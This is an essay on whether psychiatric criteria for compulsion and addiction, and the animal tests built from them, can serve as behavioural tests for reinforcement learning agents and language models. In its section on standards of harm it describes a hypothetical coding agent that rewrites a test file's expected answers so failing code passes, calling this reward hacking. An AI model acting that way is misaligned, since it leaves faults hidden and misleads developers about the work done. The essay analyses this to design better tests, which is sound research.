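# Clinical criteria for compulsion as behavioural tests for reinforcement learning agents and language models

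## What psychiatry counts as compulsion, and what a trained agent is

Compulsive behaviour is what a person keeps doing against their own goals, such as drinking that continues after it has ended the drinker's marriage. Psychiatrists recognise it, and the addictions in which it often appears, by a set of criteria such as needing more of a drug for the same effect or trying to cut down and failing. Most of the criteria describe what people do, so we can ask whether they also apply to computer programs that learn by pursuing rewards. The question has some practical interest because these programs sometimes pursue a reward in ways that defeat the purpose people built them for.

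Researchers can measure some clinical criteria for compulsion in a machine with their clinical meaning intact. Other criteria lose part of that meaning when applied to a machine, and some may have no equivalent there. Which criteria apply can also depend on the machine. A small program that learns to cross a maze offers less to examine than a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can at least produce a description of what it is trying to do.

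### The diagnostic lists

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the standard American manual of mental disorders, the DSM, whose fifth edition appeared in 2013. The DSM-5 has a single diagnosis, substance use disorder, for problems with alcohol, cannabis, opioids and other drugs, and eleven criteria for making it. Auriacombe, Serre and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosis of Addictions*, describe the four groups into which the criteria fall:

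| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | 1. Taking more of the substance, or taking it for longer, than one meant to. 2. Wanting to cut down, or trying to and failing. 3. Spending much of one's time getting the substance, using it or getting over it. 4. Craving. |
| Social impairment | 5. Failing in major duties at work, school or home. 6. Carrying on although use causes or worsens trouble with other people. 7. Giving up or cutting back important activities. |
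| Risky use | 8. Using repeatedly where it is physically dangerous. 9. Carrying on while knowing that the substance has probably caused or worsened a physical or psychological problem. |
| Pharmacological adaptation | 10. Tolerance: needing a much larger dose for the same effect, or getting much less effect from the usual dose. 11. Withdrawal: a syndrome that sets in as the drug leaves the body after long, heavy use, and that often drives the person to take more. |

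A person who meets two of the eleven criteria within twelve months qualifies for the diagnosis. Two or three criteria make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* (Hasin and colleagues, 2013) explains how the committee that revised the list chose the cut-off for diagnosis. Studies with more than 200,000 participants indicated that the criteria track a single condition that varies in degree, without a natural threshold. The committee settled on two because that number best reproduced the diagnoses under the previous edition. In one American survey of people who had drunk alcohol in the past year, 10 per cent qualified for a diagnosis under the old rules. Under the new rules, 11 per cent qualified with a threshold of two and 6 per cent with a threshold of three. Anyone who applies the list to machines therefore has no natural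 threshold to use, and whether the markers can be added up at all is a separate problem.

The committee also considered a criterion for quantity, such as five or more drinks per occasion for men, but left it out for mostly technical reasons. The criterion worsened the statistical fit in one study, and no measure of alcohol intake worked across countries. Auriacombe and colleagues argue against it on principle, because heavy use may be voluntary in someone who has no addiction. This matters for machines because a program that collects a lot of reward has usually been trained successfully.

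The criteria do not include biological tests either. Tests of blood, urine or hair detect only recent intake, and the brain abnormalities that accompany addiction overlap with those of other disorders. Diagnosis therefore relies on behaviour and on reports from patients and the people around them. This makes comparison with machines easier, because no criterion requires a particular brain chemical. Withdrawal comes closest to an exception, since its definition refers to the falling level of a substance in blood or tissue.

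The DSM-5 does not count tolerance and withdrawal toward a diagnosis of substance use disorder when they arise during appropriate medical treatment. Someone who takes an opioid painkiller for months as prescribed may come to need a higher dose and may fall ill when the supply stops. Because two criteria are enough for a diagnosis, those signs alone would otherwise qualify the patient. According to Auriacombe and colleagues, clinicians had in the past misdiagnosed patients as addicted on this evidence. The rule exists because the body adapts to a steady supply of a drug whether or not the person has lost control over taking it. Neither sign is necessary for the diagnosis.

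Gambling disorder is the only addiction without a substance that the DSM-5 fully recognises. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Gambling Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, contains its nine criteria:

1. Needing to bet more and more money to get the excitement one wants.
2. Becoming restless or irritable on trying to cut down or stop.
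3. Trying repeatedly, without success, to control, reduce or stop the gambling.
4. Preoccupation: reliving old bets, planning new ones, thinking of ways to raise the money.
5. Gambling often when distressed, for example when anxious, guilty or depressed.
6. Chasing losses, which means coming back another day to win the money back.
7. Lying to hide how much one gambles.
8. Endangering or losing an important relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling.
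9. Relying on other people's money to get out of a desperate financial situation.

A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four criteria within twelve months. Four or five count as mild, six or seven as moderate, and eight or nine as severe. The gambling must also lead to significant impairment or distress, and a manic episode must not explain it better. In its guide *Gambling Disorder*, the American Psychiatric Association treats the harm from continued gambling as the core of the condition. The amount of money lost is secondary, so a person with plenty left can still have the disorder.

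The criteria for gambling disorder are a more useful model for machines than those for substance use, because they don't involve a drug. They define tolerance in terms of stakes and excitement, and withdrawal in terms of mood. A pharmacologist can measure a drug's dose and its level in the blood, but assessing excitement depends on the gambler's own report. Chasing losses is a pattern of bets, so an observer can identify it from a record of play alone.

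### Markers that fit healthy enthusiasts

After psychiatrists adapted drug criteria for gambling, researchers adapted them again for video games, mobile phones, dancing and television series. Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*. A researcher notices that people do something often and calls it an addiction, adapts an existing questionnaire by substituting the new behaviour, and looks for the risk factors already known from drug users. In one adaptation, "tolerance" to mobile phones included the need to replace one's handset with newly released models. They also retell the case of a young woman who seemed addicted to her phone because her use was out of control and was damaging her work and social life. Closer study showed that she was repeatedly trying to reach her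 boyfriend for reassurance during bouts of acute distress, so a treatment aimed at phone use would have missed the cause.

Researchers who apply the criteria to software are repeating this procedure with a stranger subject, so it helps to know which markers go wrong. Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, put a questionnaire to 442 players of massively multiplayer online games. They analysed the answers with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions on which people's answers rise and fall together. Two groups emerged:

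- Core criteria, which belong to addiction: conflict with other people or other parts of life, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after attempts to stop, and behavioural salience, which means that the game dominates what the person does.
- Peripheral criteria, which belong to high but healthy engagement: tolerance, euphoria, and cognitive salience, which means that the game dominates what the person thinks about.

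Players' answers suggested that they meet the peripheral criteria first and that some go on to meet the core ones. Those who met the core criteria also played significantly more each week than those who met only the peripheral ones. The data are self-reports collected online, and the order of development is inferred from how often players endorsed each item. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any test on which a contented hobbyist would score highly.

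Fourteen years later, a panel of specialists reached a similar view of tolerance by a different method. In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021) surveyed 29 experts on gaming over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and rate the unsettled ones again. The panel judged whether each criterion is a feature of the disorder, separates normal from problematic play, and predicts that the problem will last. A criterion passed if at least 80 per cent of the panel rated it very or extremely important, and failed if 20 per cent or fewer did.

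Failed attempts at control separate normal from problematic play, according to 86 per cent of the panel, and the same share said this of endangering a relationship, job or education. Continued play despite known problems got 83 per cent, deceiving others about the amount of play got 17 per cent, and tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood got 10 per cent each. Withdrawal got 31 per cent, so the panel neither accepted nor rejected it, although Charlton and Danforth's data had placed it firmly in the core. While 83 per cent thought the loss of other interests was a feature of the disorder, only 55 per cent thought it distinguishes disordered players from healthy ones, who may also have given up hobbies.

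A Delphi study measures opinion, and the feedback between rounds encourages experts to agree. These experts were judging gaming, so their verdict on tolerance does not apply to heroin. But the choice of criteria has a large effect on how many people qualify. Castro-Calvo and colleagues cite a Korean study of high-risk adolescents in which 32.4 per cent met the proposed DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder and only 6.4 per cent met those of the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. The ICD-11 leaves out tolerance and withdrawal, and requires all three of impaired control, priority over other activities and continuation despite harm.

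### Compulsion, and how addiction differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder

George, Ahmed and Gilpin (2022) point out in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* that the word "compulsive" does not appear in the diagnostic criteria for substance use disorder, even though standard descriptions of addiction use it constantly. Researchers have also used the word loosely. For *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019) searched the psychiatric literature for papers on compulsivity in general and found 28. Ten gave no definition, and the rest yielded nine original ones. From these nine they built their own, which defines compulsive behaviour as repeated acts that a person feels they have to perform while aware that the acts do not fit their overall goal.

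Luigjes and colleagues regard the feeling of having to do something as the essence of compulsion, and they support this with two cases. One person loses a job through drug use but could have stopped, and knowingly took the risk. Another spends two hours a day switching a light on and off, enjoys it, and could stop at any time. From outside, both show repeated behaviour with bad or pointless results, but in their view neither person is compulsive because neither is acting against their own will. Awareness of a conflict with one's own will also separates compulsion from impulse. Someone who impulsively buys a sports car they cannot afford may want it wholeheartedly at the time and regret it only later.

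Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and addiction both involve compulsion in this sense, but at different stages. In OCD, acts such as washing one's hands twenty times are compulsive from early on, and they usually serve to ward off distress or some dreaded event. Addiction tends to begin with something the person likes and becomes compulsive later, when relief from a bad state has replaced pleasure as the main motive. The anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds to errors, is overactive in OCD patients and underactive in people with addictions. Addiction is the closer model for a program that learns from reward, because it starts with a reward that was worth having. A program that learned mainly from penalties might resemble OCD more.

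There is no agreed way to tell whether a program feels that it has to do something. Luigjes and colleagues had the same problem with animals, and accepted that experiments can test for repetition and conflict with a goal but not for the feeling. A definition for machines also has to leave the feeling out. For this purpose, compulsion is repeated behaviour that continues against the agent's own goals and is not explained by how much the agent values the result. The condition about valuation partly replaces the feeling, because it excludes the drug user who considered the risk to their job and chose to take it. It also guards against treating persistence despite punishment as compulsion itself, an error that George and colleagues find widespread in animal research. An animal may persist because the punishment hurts it less, because it never learned what causes the punishment, or because it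 wants the drug more than it wants to avoid the punishment.

### Reward, policy, value and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. For example, an agent in a small maze might earn 10 points for reaching the exit, which ends the game, and 1 point every time it steps onto a bonus tile along the way. If a researcher wants to know whether the agent pursues the bonus compulsively, the bonus is the target reward, and plays the role that cocaine or a slot machine plays in a clinical case.

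The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses: for each situation, a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What counts is total reward over time, and most training methods give less weight to rewards that come later. This is discounting. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets how steep it is, and a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ^k of its face value. The value of a situation is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

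V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the one after that, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring.

Small changes in γ can make an agent seem to have a different character. If an agent can choose between 1 point now and 10 points after 25 steps, then with γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9²⁵, or about 0.7 points, so the agent takes the single point every time. With γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth about 7.8 points, and the agent waits. The impatient agent resembles a person who cannot resist temptation, but it is doing exactly what it was trained to do. George and colleagues list steep discounting of delayed outcomes among the explanations that animal researchers should rule out before they call behaviour compulsive. With an artificial agent, researchers can look up γ.

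Patience can also keep an agent in the maze. Suppose the agent can step off the bonus tile and back on again in two moves, forever. With γ = 0.99, this loop is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or about 50 points, while the exit is worth at most 10. A well-trained agent will therefore repeat the loop and never leave. Under the definition above, the agent is not addicted, even though it looks that way to an observer, because the value of the result fully explains its behaviour.

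Agents have to estimate these values. A common method compares what the agent predicted with what it got. The prediction error is r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation), and after each step the learning algorithm shifts the old estimate slightly in the direction of the error. Because estimates can be wrong, an agent can choose actions that bring little reward even though it rates them highly. In the simplest designs, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it never acts against its own estimates. Other designs keep the policy and the value estimates in separate networks, so the agent can choose actions that conflict with its value estimates. Whether an agent can be compulsive at all may depend on which design it uses.

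### Frozen weights and context

A modern agent's policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. Researchers usually test the agent after training with the weights frozen, so only new input can change what it does.

This complicates any test of persistence. Suppose the bonus tile starts to deduct 5 points after training has ended. In many designs, the reward goes only to the training algorithm, and the agent never observes it. A frozen agent of this sort will keep stepping on the tile indefinitely because it cannot detect the lost points. Criterion 9 in the DSM-5, by contrast, concerns people who continue although they know about the harm. A fairer test lets the agent keep learning, or gives it a memory and shows it the losses.

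Language models have such a memory in the form of their context. A language model is a large network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. They then train it further with rewards, for example from human ratings or automatic checks of its answers. In ordinary use the weights are frozen. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of files, the results of programs it has run, and its own earlier output. If the context includes evidence that the model's behaviour has begun to cause harm, the model may change course with no change to its weights. The context is lost when the session ends, unless other software saves notes and supplies them next time. A claim that a model has "developed" a habit is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the change occurred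 within a conversation or over the course of training.

### Harm by which standard

Judging whether an agent persists despite harm requires a standard for harm. The DSM-5 uses more than one. Criteria 1 and 2 compare people's behaviour with their own intentions, while criterion 5 compares it with duties that employers, schools and families have a large part in setting. A trained agent can be judged against any of three standards: the training reward, the designer's intention, or the agent's own stated aim.

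They can disagree over a single act. Imagine a language model that works as a coding agent, with permission to read and change files. Its developers want it to repair faulty software, and in training they reward it whenever the software passes a set of automatic tests. Given a program that miscalculates dates, the agent writes that it will correct the date function. After two failed attempts, it opens the test file and changes the expected answers to match the faulty output, and every test passes.

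The edit succeeds by the standard of the training reward, because the agent earned full marks. By the standard of the designer's intention, it is worse than an honest failure, because the fault is still there and the tests no longer reveal it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way the designer did not intend. The edit also departs from the agent's stated aim, but it would not have done so if the agent had begun by writing that it would get the tests to pass by any available means.

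The stated aim is the standard closest to the clinical idea of acting against one's own goals, but it is also the least reliable. The policy also produces the statement, and training may have shaped it to please a reader without tying it to whatever produces the edit. The maze agent states no aim, so its behaviour can be judged only against the training reward and the designer's intention.

Editing one test file does not count as compulsion by any of the three standards, because it happened once and the reward explains it. The developers could restore the original tests before scoring, so that editing them earned no reward, and tell the agent this in its context. If the agent then wrote that it should leave the tests alone but kept editing them in task after task, its behaviour would count as compulsion by all three standards.

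## How animal research turned the criteria into tests

Researchers studying addiction in rats and other animals could not ask them about craving or failed attempts to stop, as a psychiatrist can ask a patient, so they had to replace the interview with behaviour they could count. Anyone testing a maze-solving program has to do the same, because the program cannot answer such questions either.

Most of this research uses self-administration. The experimenter connects a pump to a catheter in a rat's vein, and the rat learns that pressing a lever or poking its nose into a hole delivers an infusion. According to Belin-Rauscent and Belin, in *Animal Models of Drug Addiction*, animals will work this way for every drug that people abuse except LSD, but this does not mean that they are addicted. Thirsty monkeys worked for infusions of salt water a year before the pioneering experiments with morphine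 in rats, and Vandaele and Daeppen (2022) point out in *From concepts to treatment* that rats hold their drug intake steady under controlled conditions. Self-administration shows only that a drug works as a reward, which nobody needs to show for an agent whose designers wrote the reward.

### The three-criteria procedure

Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, looked for rats that had gone beyond ordinary cocaine use. They took three criteria from the DSM-IV, then the current edition of the manual, and built a test for each. For difficulty in stopping, they measured how often a rat tried to get cocaine while a signal showed that there was none. For strong motivation, they measured how much work a rat would do for one infusion. For continued use despite harm, they tested whether a rat would accept electric shocks to get the drug. The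 tests leave out tolerance, withdrawal, and damage to relationships and duties. Poisson, Engel and Saunders (2021), in *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, consider the last of these perhaps the hardest part of the diagnosis to study in animals.

The rats had access to cocaine for three months. Such animal studies usually last 10 to 30 days, according to CBS News, but Belin-Rauscent and Belin report that addiction-like behaviour emerges only after at least 50 daily sessions.

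Other laboratories have since adopted the procedure with small changes. Cannella, Cosa-Linan and colleagues (2020), in *Cocaine addicted rats show reduced neural activity as revealed by manganese-enhanced MRI*, describe their version in full. Each daily session had three 40-minute periods in which cocaine was available, separated by two 15-minute periods in which it was not. During the drug periods a blue light was on, and five pokes into the active hole bought one infusion. During the no-drug periods the blue light went out, a house light came on, and poking had no effect. A rat could earn at most 35 infusions per session. After 44 sessions, the researchers scored three things:

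1. Responding while the drug is unavailable. They counted the pokes that a rat made during no-drug periods and averaged them over the last three days of training. By the end of training the rat had been through 88 such periods, so it had had ample opportunity to learn what the house light meant.
2. The progressive ratio test. The first infusion cost 10 pokes, and the price then rose to 20, 30, 45, 65, 85, 115 and so on, up to 4,225. The session ended after five hours, or once an hour had passed without a new infusion. The last price that a rat paid in full is its breakpoint. A rat with a breakpoint of 115 has made 370 pokes for seven infusions, which would have cost it 35 pokes in training.
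3. Responding under foot shock. In a 40-minute session, the rat's first poke turned on a green light as a warning. The fourth poke brought a one-second shock, and the fifth brought another shock together with the cocaine. A rat that stopped after three pokes got no shock at all, and after a minute the green light went out and the sequence started again.

Researchers usually rank the rats on each test and count the top third as positive, so each rat scores from zero to three. Across several groups of rats, Belin-Rauscent and Belin put the share that meets all three criteria at 15 to 20 per cent.

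### The arithmetic of the top third

This scoring marks a third of the rats as positive on each test, however the rats behave. The share positive on all three would be 3.7 per cent (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) if the tests were unrelated, and 33 per cent if they all measured exactly the same thing. The observed 15 to 20 per cent is four to five times what chance would produce, so the three behaviours tend to occur in the same animals, although the overlap is far from complete.

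Some laboratories count the top 40 per cent on each criterion as positive, which raises the share expected to meet all three by chance to 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. Takahashi, Vengeliene and colleagues (2019) used this cut-off in *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior* and found that 7 of 36 rats (19 per cent) met all three criteria, about three times the share expected by chance.

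The pattern also appears with alcohol. Jadhav, Magistretti and colleagues (2017), in *A preclinical model for identifying rats at risk of alcohol use disorder*, trained 59 rats to press a lever for a 10 per cent alcohol solution over 80 sessions. They then ran the same three tests and scored them by the top third:

| Criteria met | Rats observed | Rats expected if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
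| 0 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 14 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 13 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.2 |

The seven rats at the bottom of the table make up 11.9 per cent of the group, which is lower than the figure for cocaine. Still, chance alone would produce seven or more in fewer than one experiment in a hundred. More rats than expected also met no criteria. In a factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the three scores, compared with about 33 per cent if the tests were unrelated. The shock test fitted this factor least well.

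After 25 sessions, the rats all drank about the same amount of alcohol, but by session 80, those that met two or three criteria drank 50 per cent more than the others. The rats that met none had gradually lost interest in the lever. Those that met two or three had also been more anxious before the long alcohol training, when they spent 12 per cent of their time in the exposed arms of a raised maze, compared with 30 per cent for the rest.

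Belin-Rauscent and Belin consider the 15 to 20 per cent of cocaine rats that meet all three criteria remarkably similar to the share of human users who become addicted. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the share of rats depends on where the experimenter sets the cutoff for a positive score. If only the top tenth on each test counted as positive, no more than 10 per cent of rats could meet all three criteria. Relative scoring would be even more misleading with programs. A researcher who trained 100 well-behaved agents and counted the top third on each test as positive would find 33 positives per test, and probably a few agents positive on all three.

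Two other findings provide better support for the procedure. In a group of 40 rats, scores on the shock test fell into two separate clusters of 27 and 13, which suggested a dividing line. Scores on the other two tests varied continuously. In an experiment described in *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits*, cluster analysis rather than a preset cut-off put 18 per cent of rats in the most shock-resistant group. The procedure also predicts behaviour that plays no part in the scoring. In the 2004 study, according to Oxford University Press' *Animal Models of Compulsive Cocaine Use*, the rats that relapsed most strongly after five days without cocaine also had higher scores on all three tests.

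The amount of cocaine a rat took is much less informative. *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration* compares rats that met all three criteria with rats that met none, and their total intake over training did not differ. This agrees with the DSM-5 committee's decision to leave quantity out of the diagnosis. But experimenters often cap the number of infusions per session, which forces intake to be similar. Belin-Rauscent and Belin report that rats meeting all three criteria escalate their intake when given longer access. In the experiment by Takahashi and colleagues, such rats took more by the end of training even with a cap.

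### Separating the search from the reward

Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, describes a task that his group developed to study drug seeking separately from drug taking. The separation is useful because cocaine is a stimulant, which may by itself change how fast a rat nose-pokes after receiving it. People with addictions also spend much of their time looking for the drug.

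In this seeking-taking task, a rat begins with only a seeking lever. Its first press starts a timer of random length. The first press after the timer runs out retracts the seeking lever and extends a taking lever. One press on the taking lever delivers cocaine, and after a pause the cycle begins again.

To study compulsion, Pelloux, Everitt and Dickinson added unpredictable punishment. In half of the cycles, the rat completed its seeking and got a shock instead of the taking lever. On average, each infusion therefore took two rounds of seeking and came with one shock, but the rat could not predict how a given round would end. Everitt considers this uncertainty closer to life outside the laboratory, where rewards are often delayed and only loosely linked to effort. After a long history of cocaine use, most rats stopped seeking under these conditions, but about 25 per cent carried on. Shocks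 for pressing the taking lever suppressed behaviour less.

Separating seeking from taking is useful in tests of artificial agents, because most of an agent's steps towards a reward earn nothing in themselves. A researcher can penalise the approach or the collection of the reward. The rats' behaviour suggests that this choice affects how compulsive an agent appears, so a report on such a test should say which was penalised.

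### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons

Addictive drugs raise dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of the brain involved in learning from reward, but they also have other effects. Cocaine, for example, raises serotonin and norepinephrine. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) tested whether dopamine alone is enough to lead to addiction. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. A virus carried the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of mice, and an optic fibre delivered laser pulses to the same place. Each mouse controlled the laser with a lever.

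These mice are the closest animal counterpart to a program that can change its own reward signal. In one influential theory, which Vandaele and Daeppen summarise, dopamine signals a prediction error like the one a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to update its value estimates. If the theory is right, pressing the lever directly triggers the signal the mouse learns from, without an external reward.

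The mice trained for 12 days. They were allowed up to 80 laser stimulations per session and were soon using them all in less than an hour. After three ordinary sessions to establish a baseline, the experimenters ran four sessions in which every third stimulation came with a mild foot shock, signalled by a new cue. Of 34 mice, 23 kept at least 80 per cent of their earlier rate, 10 cut it by more than 80 per cent, and one fell in between. When the reward was cocaine instead of laser stimulation, 5 of 22 mice persisted, and when it was sugar water, none of 13 did.

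The experimenters had adjusted the shock until it stopped mice from pressing for sugar water, so that result is less informative than it looks. The comparison between the laser and cocaine does not have this problem, and it suggests that direct stimulation makes more mice keep pressing despite the shock than cocaine does. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* describes a later cocaine experiment in which 8 mice were resistant to punishment and 27 were sensitive, so the resistant share was again 23 per cent.

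Pascoli and colleagues checked whether mice that persisted under shock were less sensitive to pain or more motivated to get the reward, since either could explain persistence without compulsion. Resistant and sensitive mice pulled their tails out of hot water equally fast, so the resistant ones were probably not less sensitive to pain. The two groups also had similar breakpoints in a progressive ratio test before the shocks began. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same result for breakpoints in a new group of mice. This fits poorly with the three-criteria procedure, in which a high breakpoint counts towards addiction. In rats the breakpoint tends to rise with resistance to shock, but in these mice it did not. The breakpoint is best read as a measure of how much an animal wants the reward rather than of compulsion.

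The laser came on five seconds after the last required press. By the end of training, the mice that would later resist the shocks pressed more often during this wait, when pressing achieved nothing. Neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, were also more excitable. When the researchers reduced activity in this region with a drug that acted only on modified neurons, 5 of 16 mice resisted the shocks, compared with 14 of the same 16 six days later without the drug. The treated sessions always came first, so some of the increase may come from further experience with the laser and the shocks.

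The same laboratory published a larger follow-up in 2018. Both groups of mice had stimulated themselves equally before the shocks, according to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018), so the persistent mice had not been keener from the start. In the persistent mice, there was a stronger connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum, a deeper region that helps to control actions. When the researchers strengthened this connection in mice that had given up, they began to press despite the shocks. Weakening it in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

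Specialists disagree about how far this mechanism extends. Many explain compulsion as a habit that the frontal cortex no longer restrains, but a frontal region seems to drive the behaviour in these mice. Lüscher and colleagues suggest in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* that the conflict may partly reflect the difference between drug seeking and drug taking. If they are right, two animals can behave alike under shock for different reasons.

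Animals that work for food slow down once they are full. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice did not slow down in this way when they worked for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in a neighbouring region. Most reinforcement learning agents also lack anything like fullness, since a bonus tile gives the same reward on the thousandth visit as on the first.

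### What a trained agent can supply

The animal experiments depend on an identified target reward, a known history of exposure, a comparison reward, and differences between individuals. Reinforcement learning agents can supply all four, but language models supply them less completely.

The target reward is easy to identify in a reinforcement learning agent because it is written into the program, so the progressive ratio test can be more precise than it is in animals. Suppose that each step subtracts 0.01 points from an agent's score, a bonus adds 1 point, there is no discounting, and the agent can stop at any time without penalty. If the number of steps required for the bonus rises through the series that Cannella and colleagues used, an ideal agent completes 85 steps, for a net gain of 0.15 points, but stops when the requirement reaches 115, which would lose it 0.15. Its breakpoint is therefore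 85. If the bonus is worth 2 points, the ideal breakpoint rises to 185, although the agent is no more compulsive. Only a breakpoint above the ideal needs further explanation, and nobody can calculate the ideal for a rat.

A researcher testing a language model has to establish what its target is. Developers train these models on several rewards at once, and the model receives none of them in ordinary use. The researcher can name a target, such as passing a set of automatic tests, but has to show separately that the model pursues it. How heavily to weigh effort is also unclear, because training may or may not have penalised long answers. A progressive ratio test on a language model therefore gives a breakpoint but no ideal breakpoint to compare it with.

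The history of exposure is better documented in machines than in any animal. Researchers can save an agent at any point in training and test a copy, which leaves the original unchanged. Animal researchers cannot do this, and punishment may alter a rat's behaviour long after the shocks end. Cannella and colleagues ran the shock test last. A language model's developer has its training records, but outside researchers usually do not. They can still control the much shorter history within a single conversation.

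The rats kept learning during the tests, and they had already spent weeks learning what the house light meant. An agent tested with frozen weights may ignore a "no reward" signal that was absent from its training, simply because it never learned what the signal means. Before counting its responses as a failure to stop, the researcher has to show that the agent can use the signal, for example by checking that it stops when the signal applies to a less valuable reward.

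A comparison reward helps separate compulsion from a general tendency to keep going. Animal researchers use sugar water or food as the comparison, but they cannot make a sip of sugar water exactly equal to an infusion of cocaine. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* let mice choose between the laser and a natural reward before adding shocks to the laser.

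The two rewards in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients* still differ in kind, but a maze designer can add a second tile that gives the same number of points at the same distance. If the agent persists with one tile and abandons the other under an identical penalty, the size of the reward cannot explain the difference. For language models, researchers have no common unit for matching two goals so exactly.

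Persistence is hard to interpret when there is no alternative. Vandaele and Daeppen ask whether an animal that can only take a drug or do nothing has a disorder or merely lacks other choices. The same doubt applies to an agent in a maze with a single source of points.

The mice in the 2018 experiments were genetically identical but still divided into two groups. The laboratory could not yet explain why, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018), but suggested that life experience might have altered how the animals' genes work. Researchers can set up a close parallel with small software agents by training a hundred of them with the same program and different random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's starting weights and its chance choices during training. If a fifth of the agents then persist under a penalty and the rest stop, the researchers can check saved copies from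 earlier in training to find when the two groups began to differ.

Large language models are too expensive to train by the hundred. A researcher can hold a thousand conversations with one model, but these are a thousand observations of a single individual. Ranking the conversations and counting the top third as positive would not show whether the model is compulsive. Testing a language model requires a fixed threshold, such as the same model's behaviour on a matched task or under a different instruction, and the rat experiments do not provide one.

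## Reinforcement learning agents built to be addicted

A test for compulsion in trained agents first needs to be tried on agents known to be compulsive and on agents known not to be, just as a new blood test is tried on people with and without the disease. Otherwise, a long run of negative results could mean either that no agent is compulsive or that the test does not work. Researchers can build compulsive agents, and since 2004 several have published programs that they describe as addicted. Whether these programs can serve as known positive cases depends on what the researchers changed. Some gave the agent a bigger reward, one changed its learning rule, and others made its environment too complicated for it to work out.

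### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

The oldest of these programs models cocaine addiction. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) starts from the theory that short bursts of dopamine carry the brain's prediction error. Once an animal fully expects a reward, the error is zero and learning stops. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the drug. If the brain treats the extra dopamine as a prediction error, the animal will keep learning to expect more from the drug, however much it already expects.

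A lever that gives a single reward is enough to show the mechanism. Ignore discounting, and suppose that nothing else of value follows the reward. If the reward is R and the agent's current estimate of the lever is V, the prediction error δ (delta) is R − V. After each press the agent moves its estimate by a fixed fraction η (eta) of the error:

V ← V + ηδ

Each press closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so V approaches R and stays there.

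Redish gives the drug two components. R is an ordinary reward, which accounts for the appeal of early use, and D is the chemical surge. With the same simplifications, the error for the drug is

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

The first expression in the brackets is the usual error plus D. The second keeps the error from falling below D, however high the estimate V climbs. Without this minimum, V would settle at R + D, and the drug would act only as a slightly larger reward. With it, V keeps rising by ηD at every press once it has passed R.

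The table shows how the estimates change when R = 1 and D = 0.025, the values in one of Redish's simulations, and the learning rate η is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Rewards received | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.025 | Drug (R = 1, D = 0.025, with floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.020 | 1.037 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |
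| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 25.912 |

For the first 36 presses, the drug affects the agent exactly as an ordinary reward of 1.025 would. After that, the agent's estimate of the drug's value keeps rising instead of levelling off at 1.025, although the drug delivers exactly what it did at the start. If a second lever gives an ordinary reward of 3, the agent comes to prefer the drug lever at the 836th press, when its estimate of the drug passes 3, even though the drug's actual reward is smaller.

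In Redish's simulations, the agent chose between options with probabilities that depended on their estimated values, so it did not take the drug every time. It chose the drug more often as it gained experience, and less often when the alternative reward was larger. When the cost of each choice rose, the agent chose both the drug and natural rewards less often, but the decline was about half as steep for the drug. Economists call such demand inelastic. Redish suggests that the model may explain why paying people with vouchers to stay off cocaine works only partly. The model also implies that vouchers should work best early on, before the drug's estimated value has grown.

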